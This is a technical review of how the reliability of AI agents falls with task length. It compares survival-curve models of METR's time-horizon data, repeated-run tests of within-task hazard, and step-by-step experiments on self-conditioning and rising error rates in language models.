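Moss fitted a model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random amount specific to that task. He estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. He then distinguished the typical horizon, based on a task of average difficulty for its length, from the marginal horizon, based on a task picked at random.

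Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon and a log-logistic curve with β = 1, so that it passes an average 15-minute task 80% of the time. If half of all 15-minute tasks are one standard deviation harder than average and the other half are one standard deviation easier, they are as hard as average tasks of 70 minutes and three minutes. The agent passes 46% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones, or 70% overall. The hard tasks lower the pass rate more than the easy ones raise it, because success on an average task is already close to the maximum. At 60 minutes the two effects cancel, so the two definitions agree at 50%.

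For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. METR researchers replied that their curve already pools easy and hard tasks at each length, which makes it closer to the marginal horizon. Moss conceded that he had wrongly described METR's method as typical.

That left the size of the gap unexplained. For what one researcher took to be Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and his marginal horizon was 5 minutes, while METR's horizon was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He thought Moss's came out so low because Moss treated guessed human times like measured ones, so errors in the guesses look like differences in difficulty and widen the spread. This seems right to me, and Moss thought his marginal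 horizon of about six minutes for the best models sounded short. Moss's distinction is useful, but his factor of ten is probably not reliable.

### Alexander Barry and the errors in human times

In March 2026 Alexander Barry, writing for METR, examined how much the horizons depend on the choice of curve by trying eleven alternatives to METR's, including Hamilton's Weibull. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. In a stricter test than Hamilton's, on task families left out of the fit, the Weibull and the log-logistic again predicted results about equally well.

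Barry's work on the human times matters more for κ. He estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Such errors mix some short tasks in with long ones and vice versa, which flattens the survival curve and lowers κ.

To estimate the effect, he added further random errors to the human times, refitted the curve and measured how far the horizons moved. He then extrapolated back to estimate the horizons that error-free times would give. METR reports the adjusted Weibull horizons for Opus 4.6 and the size of each adjustment. The unadjusted horizons and the values of κ in this table follow from those figures.

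| Tasks | Human times | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | As recorded | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 0.50 |
| All | Adjusted for errors | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 0.66 |
| Private only | As recorded | 7 h 27 min | 56 min | 0.54 |
| Private only | Adjusted for errors | 5 h 13 min | 1 h 7 min | 0.74 |

On these figures, errors in the human times account for a third or more of the gap between Opus 4.6's κ and 1, but adjusting for them does not restore a constant hazard. The adjustment is also very rough. When Barry added about as much error as he thought the data already contained, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%, and he cautions against relying on the exact numbers. Nobody has published the same adjustment to κ for the other models.

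### What the middle of the curve can't settle

Survival curves that fit METR's data about equally well give very different predictions at high reliability. The table shows three of these curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 19 min | 9 min | 52 s | 5 s | 0.4% |
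| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 min | 2.6 min | 3 s | 0.07 s | 9% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 11 min | 3.8 min | 12 s | 0.6 s | 16% |

The Weibull and log-logistic models give 80% horizons within two minutes of each other, but their 99% horizons differ almost fourfold. The exponential's 99% horizon is 17 times the Weibull's. The 99% horizon also varies widely within Hamilton's own range for κ. A κ of 0.9 would give 33 seconds instead of 3.

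On short tasks, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to t^κ under the Weibull and t^β under the log-logistic. To match the log-logistic near the 50% horizon, the Weibull must have a κ smaller than β, so its chance of failure shrinks more slowly as tasks get shorter. In this example, each extra nine of reliability divides the horizon by 10 under the exponential, by 18 under the log-logistic and by 46 under the Weibull.

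Published figures for this gap are inconsistent. Hamilton writes that the Weibull horizon at 99.9% is ten times shorter than the log-logistic one, and later that it is 100 times shorter. The example supports his first figure, with a gap of 3.7-fold at 99%, 9.7-fold at 99.9% and 25-fold at 99.99%. The gap would reach 100-fold only above 99.999%. Ord writes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. If the two curves are equally steep at the 50% horizon, that requires a κ of about 0.3, which is below even the human value.

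A different curve shape could shorten the high-reliability horizons further. One of Barry's alternatives gives every task at least a 0.5% chance of failure, however short it is, and it predicted unseen results about as well as METR's curve. Adding that minimum to the log-logistic in the table reduces the 99% horizon from 12 seconds to 5 and leaves no 99.9% horizon.

More results from tasks near the 50% horizon will not show which curve is right, because the curves nearly agree there. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Far less than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, because if flaws capped every agent's success rate at 98%, every measured 99% horizon would be zero. Hamilton thinks that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Until someone collects such data,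 a 99% horizon calculated from a 50% horizon depends mostly on the choice of curve.

The choice of distribution also changes Ord's estimate of how long high reliability will lag behind 50% success. If κ stays fixed and horizons double every seven months, the best agent's 99% horizon reaches today's 50% horizon after 43 months under the exponential, 58 under the log-logistic and 71 under the Weibull. If horizons double every four months, it takes 24, 33 and 41 months respectively.

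## Ruiqi Zhao's test using repeated runs of the same task

Fergus Hamilton and Toby Ord concluded from fitted curves that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, argues that such curves cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Zhao then used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks to try to separate the two explanations.

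### How a mixture imitates a falling hazard

Suppose an agent faces easy and hard tasks, equally common at every length. The hazard is constant within each kind, with a half-life of 200 minutes on easy tasks and 20 minutes on hard ones. At 60 minutes the agent passes 81% of the easy tasks and 12.5% of the hard ones, or 47% overall. At 120 minutes it passes 66% and 1.6%, or 34% overall. If all the tasks had the same constant hazard, the success rate at 120 minutes would be 22%, the square of the rate at 60 minutes.

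The pooled rates alone imply a hazard of 1.9% per minute at the start, 0.8% at 60 minutes and 0.4% at 120, although no task in the example has a falling hazard. The pooled hazard falls because the agent soon fails the hard tasks. Easy tasks make up 87% of the 60-minute tasks it passes and 98% of the 120-minute tasks it passes.

Demographers described this effect in the 1970s, and survival analysts call the underlying differences frailty. A tenfold difference in half-life is not extreme for METR's suite. In the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss notes that a sizable proportion of the tasks are as hard for AI models as average tasks 22 times as long.

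### What the pooled curve leaves open

Zhao generalises the example with a model in which a task that takes a person t minutes has its own success probability:

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^c)

Here s is a scale shared by all tasks, and Z is a multiplier for how risky the particular task is. The within-task shape c is like Hamilton's κ, but it describes a single task instead of the survival curve across many tasks. If c is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on.

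Averaging over tasks with different values of Z flattens the pooled curve, so its slope sets a minimum for c but no maximum. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any c of at least β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ from any c of at least κ. A log-logistic curve with β = 0.8 fits tasks with a falling hazard (c = 0.9), a constant one (c = 1) or a rising one (c = 2) equally well. If β is 1, the hazard must be constant or rising, and if β is above 1, it must be rising.

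Hamilton's values of κ, about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, are therefore only lower bounds on c. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty that all had constant hazards, a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a κ of 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for any leading model.

A published pair of horizons shows which case applies, because β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is a quarter or less of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve allows all three kinds of hazard. Testing more tasks once each would not resolve this ambiguity, which would remain even if METR knew the curve perfectly.

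### Two runs of the same task

In the two-group example, the chance that two separate runs of the same 60-minute task both succeed is 34%, the average of 0.81² and 0.125². One run of a 120-minute task has the same chance of success because, under a constant hazard, two hours carry the same risk whether the agent spends them on one task or on two attempts at a one-hour task. This is true of both easy and hard tasks, so it is true of any mixture of them.

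If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than the first. Two runs of a one-hour task are then safer than one run of a two-hour task, and have the same chance as one run of a task somewhat shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, they match a task longer than two hours. In Zhao's model, the exact relation is

pass²(t) = S(2^(1/c) × t)

where S is the single-run survival curve and pass² is the probability that two runs both succeed. On a log₂ time axis, where each unit is a doubling, the pass² curve is the single-run curve shifted by 1/c towards shorter tasks. The formula follows in one step from the one for p. Squaring p doubles the exponent, and so does multiplying t by 2^(1/c). Z is the same on both sides, so nobody needs to know how difficulty is spread across tasks.

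The table applies the formula to an agent with a one-hour horizon and a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8.

| Within-task hazard | c | One run of a 60-minute task succeeds | Two runs of it both succeed | Length at which two runs both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 25 min |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% | 30 min |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% | 42 min |
| Agent always passes or always fails each task | No finite value | 50% | 50% | 60 min |

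Agreement between runs provides the missing information because it shows how much the tasks differ. An agent that passes half of all 60-minute tasks could have an even chance on each one, or it could always pass half of them and always fail the rest. Repeated runs agree much more often in the second case. The more the tasks differ, the more pooling flattens the curve, so the steeper the curve for each task must be to produce a given pooled slope. At that slope, high agreement therefore points to a rising hazard and low agreement to a falling one.

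Agreement between runs does not by itself show whether the hazard rises or falls, because tasks with different constant hazards also produce more agreement. In the two-group example, six runs of a 60-minute task would all agree 37% of the time, compared with 3% if the agent had a 47% chance of success on every task. The 83% unanimity that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data is therefore not enough to show a rising hazard. They added a parameter for the correlation between runs, which gives less weight to extra runs of a task because they mostly repeat the earlier results, but they did not study hazards within tasks.

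In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) prove a related result: if the success probability varies between tasks, pass^r is always higher than the single-run rate raised to the power r. They propose using the gap as a sign of hidden differences between tasks. In the example, pass^2 is 34%, while the single-run rate squared is 22%. The same differences make retries less useful. The chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is 60%, compared with 72% if the runs were independent attempts at a task with a 47% success rate.

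A weaker version of the test does not assume a Weibull hazard. Two runs of a task always carry twice the accumulated risk of one run. If the average hazard never rises with length, a task twice as long carries at most twice the risk, so the pass² curve must lie at least one doubling of task length to the left of the single-run curve. A smaller gap is evidence against a constant or falling hazard.

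### METR's runs

Zhao applied the test to both public releases of METR's run-level data. TH1.0, the data for the first suite, has about 41,600 runs, and TH1.1 has about 24,000. The releases share 155 tasks, so the two results are not independent.

Zhao first fitted a log-logistic curve to each model's single-run success rates. For every task, Zhao calculated the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. If an agent passed four of six runs, both runs succeeded in 6 of the 15 pairs, or 40%. Squaring the success rate would give 44%, which is too high because it also pairs each run with itself. Fitting the same curve to these shares, with its slope held fixed, gives the shift 1/c. Zhao estimated the margins of error by repeating the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the task families.

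No model showed a clearly falling within-task hazard. Zhao tested more than 600 combinations of model and analysis variant, with variants such as leaving out the shortest tasks or weighting all tasks equally. The 95% interval for 1/c did not lie entirely above 1 in any of them. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence that there is none. Many of the intervals contain 1, and some models have wide intervals.

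The results favour a rising hazard for the leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The interval for 1/c was entirely below 1 for all five leading models in TH1.0 and for nine of the ten in TH1.1.

This result could come from runs that agree for reasons unrelated to the task. If METR launches several runs together and a server fault makes them all fail, the estimate of c will be too high. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, treating runs as one batch if no gap between consecutive start times exceeded an hour. Only five leading models in TH1.1 had enough such pairs.

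| Data | Model | 1/c | 95% interval | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20–0.76 | 2.7 |
| TH1.0 | o3 | 0.39 | 0.17–0.76 | 2.6 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12–0.54 | 3.3 |
| TH1.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.79 | 2.3 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03–0.61 | 4.1 |
| TH1.1 | Claude 4 Opus | 0.67 | 0.37–1.19 | 1.5 |
| TH1.1 | o3 | 0.46 | 0.21–0.88 | 2.2 |
| TH1.1 | GPT-5 | 0.45 | 0.23–0.82 | 2.2 |
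| TH1.1 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.52 | 0.27–0.97 | 1.9 |
| TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.28–1.05 | 1.8 |

All five intervals for 1/c in TH1.0 and three of the five in TH1.1 lie below 1. Some values of c are very high. Taken literally, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's c of 4.1 means that its hazard is nearly nine times as high two hours into a task as after one hour. But the top of its interval for 1/c corresponds to a c of only 1.6, which would raise the hazard by about half over the same hour.

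For o3 and GPT-5 in TH1.0, the pooled curve already implies a rising hazard under Zhao's model, without repeated runs, because the fitted β is slightly above 1 (1.07 and 1.11). But Hamilton's Weibull fits gave a κ below 1 for every model, which allows a constant hazard, and the two kinds of curve fit METR's data about equally well. The conclusion from the pooled curve therefore depends on which kind is used. Repeated runs add the most for the other three TH1.0 models and for TH1.1, where only one of the ten leading models had a β above 1.

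Zhao reports that *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, uses the same METR runs to estimate the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On average, this pass⁴ horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon in TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter in TH1.1. Under a constant within-task hazard, it would be four times shorter, because four runs carry four times the risk of one. In Zhao's model, the observed ratios correspond to a 1/c of about 0.61 and 0.63, or a c of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría interprets the ratio as a reliability gap between what an agent can do once and what it can do every time, and does not discuss hazards. The figures are averages over many models, including weak ones, and correlated runs would affect them in the same way, so they are not independent support for a rising hazard.

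### Tasks that people actually timed

The result for TH1.1 disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times, as none of the ten leading models then has an interval below 1. In TH1.0, three of five still do. When the analysis uses only tasks with estimated times, none of the six TH1.1 models that Zhao could test has an interval below 1 either.

Smaller samples widen the intervals, which explains some of this. But the estimates also move towards a constant hazard. Across all the TH1.1 models that Zhao could analyse, the median 1/c was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks only and 0.98 with estimated times only. The last median covers 13 models and the others cover 20, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, it is suspicious that the effect is weaker in both subsets than in the full data.

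One explanation is that the two kinds of task follow different survival curves and their proportions vary with task length. Zhao shows that this variation can bias 1/c in either direction. In a constructed example with a true value of 0.5, the estimate could be as high as 0.70 or as low as 0.32. The proportions do vary in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have estimated times, but the share is far higher among the longest tasks, few of which METR has timed.

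Some of the estimates are also poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The statistician who commented on Moss's post recalled hearing that, among some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times.

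Errors in human times do not necessarily favour Zhao's conclusion. If a recorded time is the true time plus random noise, as when METR happens to hire a slow contractor, the noise flattens the fitted curve and makes 1/c too large, so a rising hazard is harder to detect. When Zhao tried to remove noise of the size Alexander Barry had estimated for METR, the median 1/c for leading models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in TH1.1 and from 0.39 to 0.34 in TH1.0. But if true times are scattered around the recorded one, as can happen when a researcher assigns one typical time to several tasks that vary, the original estimate was already right and the adjustment goes too far. METR's data probably contain both kinds of error, and outcomes alone are not enough to determine how much there is of each.

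### What the result rests on

The test assumes that runs of a task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. Using runs from different batches removes the effect of a shared server fault, but not the effect of causes that persist for weeks or of a tendency to rerun tasks because of how they turned out. Zhao compared same-batch with different-batch pairs of runs and found no extra agreement within batches, but simulations showed that this check would usually miss a moderate correlation. Only a large correlation would overturn the result on its own. Bringing 1/c up to 1 would take a leftover correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 for the TH1.0 models and 0.26 to 0.65 for the TH1.1 models.

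The spread of difficulty, Z, must also be the same among short and long tasks. METR's suite was not built to meet this condition, since its shortest tasks are nearly all single actions. Leaving out the single actions, or using HCAST alone, made no difference to Zhao's counts. These checks remove the most obvious mismatch, but the variety of tasks within HCAST could still change with length.

The analysis also assumes that the pooled curve is log-logistic. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found violates this assumption, though it has little effect on the strong models used for the main result. When Zhao dropped the assumption and let the pooled curve take any falling shape, the intervals became too wide to be informative.

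A further check estimates c from three runs instead of two, which should give the same value if the statistical model is right. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 AI models in TH1.1 and 3 of 31 in TH1.0, including only one leading model. A single shape for all tasks therefore describes some AI models poorly, but there was little sign of this among the leading ones, which matter most here.

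The hardest assumption to accept is that a long task behaves like a short one continued. Zhao's c describes what happens within a run only if the first hour of an eight-hour task is as risky as a one-hour task. METR's data can't be used to test this, because METR gives each task one length. The benchmark by Khanal and colleagues suggests that the assumption is false in at least some cases, since one model's runs were far more likely to end before the first subtask was complete when the task was very long. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, success on each kind of task can fall faster with length than a constant hazard predicts, even if the risk doesn't rise during a run.

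The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports a separate interval for each model and variant without correcting for the number of tests. Shared bias is probably a bigger problem than chance, because all the models attempted the same tasks with the same recorded times, and a flaw in the tasks or times would affect every row of the table. Zhao discloses that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the derivation, coding and drafting, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. The shift formula can be verified by hand in a few lines, but the data analysis involves many more choices, and nobody has yet published an independent replication.

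### What a rising hazard would mean

If all the assumptions hold, a c above 1 means that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, as one would expect if early mistakes made later ones more likely. Zhao also gives an interpretation that does not involve the course of a run, which is that the difficulty of a task for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs for it.

Missing skills, which can look like Ord's half-life in pooled data, could also produce a high c. If every run of a task ends at the same obstacle, c has no upper limit. The hazard rises within the task, from zero before the obstacle to certain failure at it, but the agent has not become less careful. Missing skills seem a more natural explanation for values of c like 3 or 4 than steadily worsening performance.

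An agent that fails because its mistakes compound might do better with a fresh start halfway through, while one that lacks a skill needs to gain it or have a person do that part. Repeated runs of whole tasks cannot distinguish these cases because they show only whether each run passed.

Repeated runs may also agree less often outside METR's suite. AI as Normal Technology's *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* describes a study that ran each task five times on two benchmarks, one of general-assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. The study found that agents often fail on repeated attempts at tasks they can solve. The researchers paraphrased the instructions between runs, which may account for some of the disagreement. Less agreement would mean a lower c for any given pooled curve.

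According to Zhao, Pranay Mahendrakar's preprint *Three hazards under one horizon*, also from October 2026, argues that Ord's constant hazard, models in which each step gets worse, and METR's log-logistic curve describe different levels of the same data. On this view, the pooled hazard can fall across tasks while the risk per step rises within a run. The preprint's full title adds that the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account is right, whereas "every high-reliability forecast does". Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators publish how each task's success rate is distributed over repeated attempts, instead of one fitted curve per agent.

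That would help with differences between tasks but would not show what happens during a run. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on nested versions of one task, such as its first quarter, its first half and the whole. Researchers could then see directly whether the risk is higher in the second half than in the first, and could deliberately insert a mistake to see whether the agent recovers. The alternative is a task so simple that a program can score every step, as in the running-sum experiment.

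## The running-sum experiment, which measured accuracy step by step

METR's data record only whether each run passed, so they can't show when a run went wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had language models keep a running total of numbers, a task simple enough for a program to score every answer. They found that the models became less accurate as the task went on, and that a model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. They presented the paper in April 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

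### A task with nothing to plan

The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one or more of the words, called keys, and must reply with the running total of all values so far. In the paper's sample conversation, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the right reply to those two keys is 57. The next two, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring the total to −39.

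Sinha and colleagues divide a long task into planning (deciding what to do), knowledge (knowing how) and execution (doing it). In this experiment, the keys supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so only execution can fail. They ran it partly to settle a 2025 dispute over whether models fail at long Tower of Hanoi puzzles because they can't reason or only because they make mistakes carrying out the moves.

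They measure accuracy in three ways:

- Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model adds one key's value correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong.
- Turn accuracy is the same for a whole turn, which may contain several keys.
- Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far.

If a model answered 60 instead of 57 in the sample conversation and then answered −36, its second turn would count as correct, because −36 is 60 minus 96. But the run would already have failed by the task measure.

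This design ensures that three of the five assumptions behind p^n hold. Every key affects the total, task accuracy treats any mistake as final, and each step is one lookup and one addition. The experiment can therefore test the other two assumptions, that all steps are equally hard and that they fail independently.

### Accuracy per turn

The main experiment used open-weight models from 2025, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). Each model did 100 runs with one key per turn and had to reply with only the total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

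With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, Qwen3-32B would have taken 69 turns to drop below a 50% success rate. It did so by turn 15, which requires an average accuracy below 95.5% per turn, so its accuracy must have fallen soon after its nearly perfect start. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains from size did not shrink within the range tested, although each family had only three or four sizes.

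Models did each part of the step almost perfectly over many turns when Sinha and colleagues gave them only lookups, or only pairs of numbers to add. When the models received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Multiplying the success rates for lookup and addition, as if the two failed independently, would predict almost no errors on the combined task. An agent's accuracy on a compound step therefore can't be calculated from its accuracy on the parts.

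Qwen3-32B did worse when the same keys were spread over many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long turns and badly in between. Under p^n, dividing the same keys into more or fewer turns should make no difference.

A small share of the errors were answers in the wrong format, not arithmetic mistakes. The share was larger for Qwen3-8B, which sometimes wrote a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" when the rules allowed only the total.

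### Self-conditioning

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in which they controlled the share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. This effect of length alone shrank with model size, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and it affected the largest models too.

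Even with an error-free history, the same operation becomes more error-prone later in the conversation, which breaks the assumption that all steps are equally hard. Self-conditioning breaks the assumption of independence, but it can't lower task accuracy, because task accuracy counts only runs without mistakes, and those runs have no earlier mistakes in their history. The rapid fall in Qwen3-32B's task accuracy must therefore have another cause, probably the growing length of the conversation.

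Self-conditioning makes average accuracy misleading. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns until its first mistake and on 10% of turns afterwards. The chance of a run with no mistakes in 100 turns is 0.99^100, or 37%. But accuracy averaged over all turns and runs is 95.7%, which would put that chance at 0.957^100, or about 1%. Turn accuracy would also fall from 99% to 93% over the 100 turns, even though the risk of a first mistake stays at 1% per turn.

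It matters more when an agent can repair its mistakes. A repaired mistake usually stays in the agent's context, where it could make later steps more likely to fail, so the agent may lose more than the time spent on the repair.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model continues the patterns it sees, so a history full of wrong totals leads it to produce more of them. Gemma3-12B did better when they showed it only the most recent turns, which removed most of its old mistakes. It didn't need the older turns, because each total depends only on the previous total and the new key. Asking models to check their previous total first worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models early on but filled up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 models made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

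Similar effects have been found in conversations. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy fell faster when models saw their own answers to earlier questions than when they saw correct ones. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) attributes 70 to 90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's previous responses. That range overstates self-conditioning because it includes responses that looked correct but were misleading once the user added more information.

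### Thinking models and the 2025 step counts

Models trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Asking a Gemma3 model to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning.

One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the conversation does not keep the thinking from earlier turns, so the model starts over each turn. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their previous answers. Such a model presumably has to add up all the keys again, which keeps earlier mistakes from carrying over but makes every turn longer than the last.

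They also measured how many keys a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. The table gives the results for thinking models, all from 2025. The last column shows the error rate that would produce each result if the hazard were constant.

| Model | Keys added in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per key |
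|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These counts are not comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns because the models received all the keys at once, could reason at length, and could check their work before giving one answer. A model could also, in principle, do addition in parallel instead of one key at a time. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplying chains of 2×2 matrices, which is believed to be harder to do in parallel. Models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again helped a great deal.

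### Longer answers and a steeper curve

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured how success changes with length when the answer is one long string. They tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models without tools on three kinds of problem:

- replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet
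- adding two numbers with the same number of digits
- multiplying strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics that follow a small multiplication table

An answer counted only if every position was right. Success fell faster than exponentially on all 19 combinations of model and task. They describe the curves with the formula

S(N) = exp(−ε₀ × N × g^(N−1))

where N is the length of the string, ε₀ is the error rate for the shortest string and g is the factor by which the error rate grows with each extra position. If g is 1, the formula is the multiplicative model. The fitted values of g ran from 1.003 to 1.10, which seems small, but an error rate that grows by 1% per position grows 2.7-fold over 100 positions.

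The length at which models got half the answers right ranged from 7 letters (Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet) to 344 digits (Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition). The table compares exponential decay with the fitted curves that bend least and most sharply.

| Length, relative to the 50% length | Exponential | Least bent | Most bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | 86% | 97% |
| One half | 71% | 73% | 89% |
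| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 35% | 31% | 5% |
| Twice | 25% | 18% | practically 0 |

Hou and colleagues call the fall an "accuracy cliff", but the term suits only some of their curves. On an exponential curve, the distance between the 80% and 20% lengths is exactly twice the 50% length. On their curves, it was between 0.61 and 1.55 times the 50% length, so the steepest drop abruptly and the others are closer to a steadily accelerating decline.

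The exact formula is not important, because three other two-parameter curves fitted about as well. The Weibull curve that Hamilton used fitted best on 14 of the 19, with a κ above 1, whereas Hamilton found a κ below 1 on METR's tasks. This difference is expected from Zhao's argument about mixtures, since Hou's problems of a given length are nearly all equally hard, while METR's vary widely in difficulty.

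Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions are not independent, but their data show only that the error rate is not constant. If every letter were harder to convert in a 100-letter string than in a 10-letter one, success would fall faster than exponentially even if each letter failed independently. Earlier mistakes can't explain the curve, for the same reason that self-conditioning can't lower task accuracy. The test scores only whole strings, so it can't show whether errors become more common towards the end of a long string or are more common throughout it.

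The most useful experiment splits the problem into parts, which makes no difference if accuracy follows p^n but should help if the error rate grows with length. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Pauli strings, the length at which accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less under the strictest scoring, because it often made mistakes when combining correct partial answers.

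Each prompt contained ten problems, which the model answered in a single reply, so GPT-5's 50% length of 167 letters corresponds to about 1,670 letters per reply. This complicates comparisons with other step counts.

### Three error rates in one run

Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) scored several parts of each step separately. The model, Qwen3-8B without thinking, kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it received a record with a four-character code and two numbers, and had to write how many records it had seen, copy the code and add the numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran 20 ledgers on each of two machines and measured the hazard directly, as the chance of an error of one kind given no earlier error of that kind.

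The three parts behaved differently:

| Part of the step | Errors on the first machine | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the records | None in 8,000 steps | Constant |
| Copying the code and adding | 0.37% to 0.49% per step throughout | Roughly constant |
| Recognising duplicates | 0.19% per step before step 200, 1.1% after | Rising |

Copying and adding fit the multiplicative model best, although their error rate could have as much as doubled in the second half, given the margin of error. Duplicate errors rose partly because later steps were harder. Codes that reappear after 150 or 300 steps can only occur late in the ledger, and the model tended to miss them. It missed codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps no more often late than early. The other late errors were new codes wrongly flagged as duplicates, which rose from 1 of 3,860 new codes before step 200 to 39 of 3,740 after it, perhaps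 because there were more old codes to confuse them with.

Self-conditioning probably doesn't explain the rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the rate of duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, though that is only eight errors in total.

Two changes made the counter suddenly unreliable. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines and rarely recovered. A list of the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors, as intended, but also broke the counter in every run. Adding and copying were hardly affected, so a single accuracy figure for the whole step would have hidden the counter's failures.

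In a follow-up, Serval added 10 to the model's own count once, after about 100 steps. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because each later step correctly added one, and would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' definition of turn accuracy. When the model was reminded of the true count before every message, it corrected the counter within two steps in all 20 runs. So the error was absorbing only when the model did not receive the correct count from outside.

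Larger Qwen3 models recognised duplicates better. After step 173, the hazard was 1.3% per step with 8 billion parameters, 0.16% with 14 billion and 0.05% with 32 billion. The largest model tended to either make a mistake within 25 steps (5 of 20 runs) or make none at all (6 of 20). This split would make the hazard fall over time, but it is not significant under Serval's stricter correction for multiple tests.

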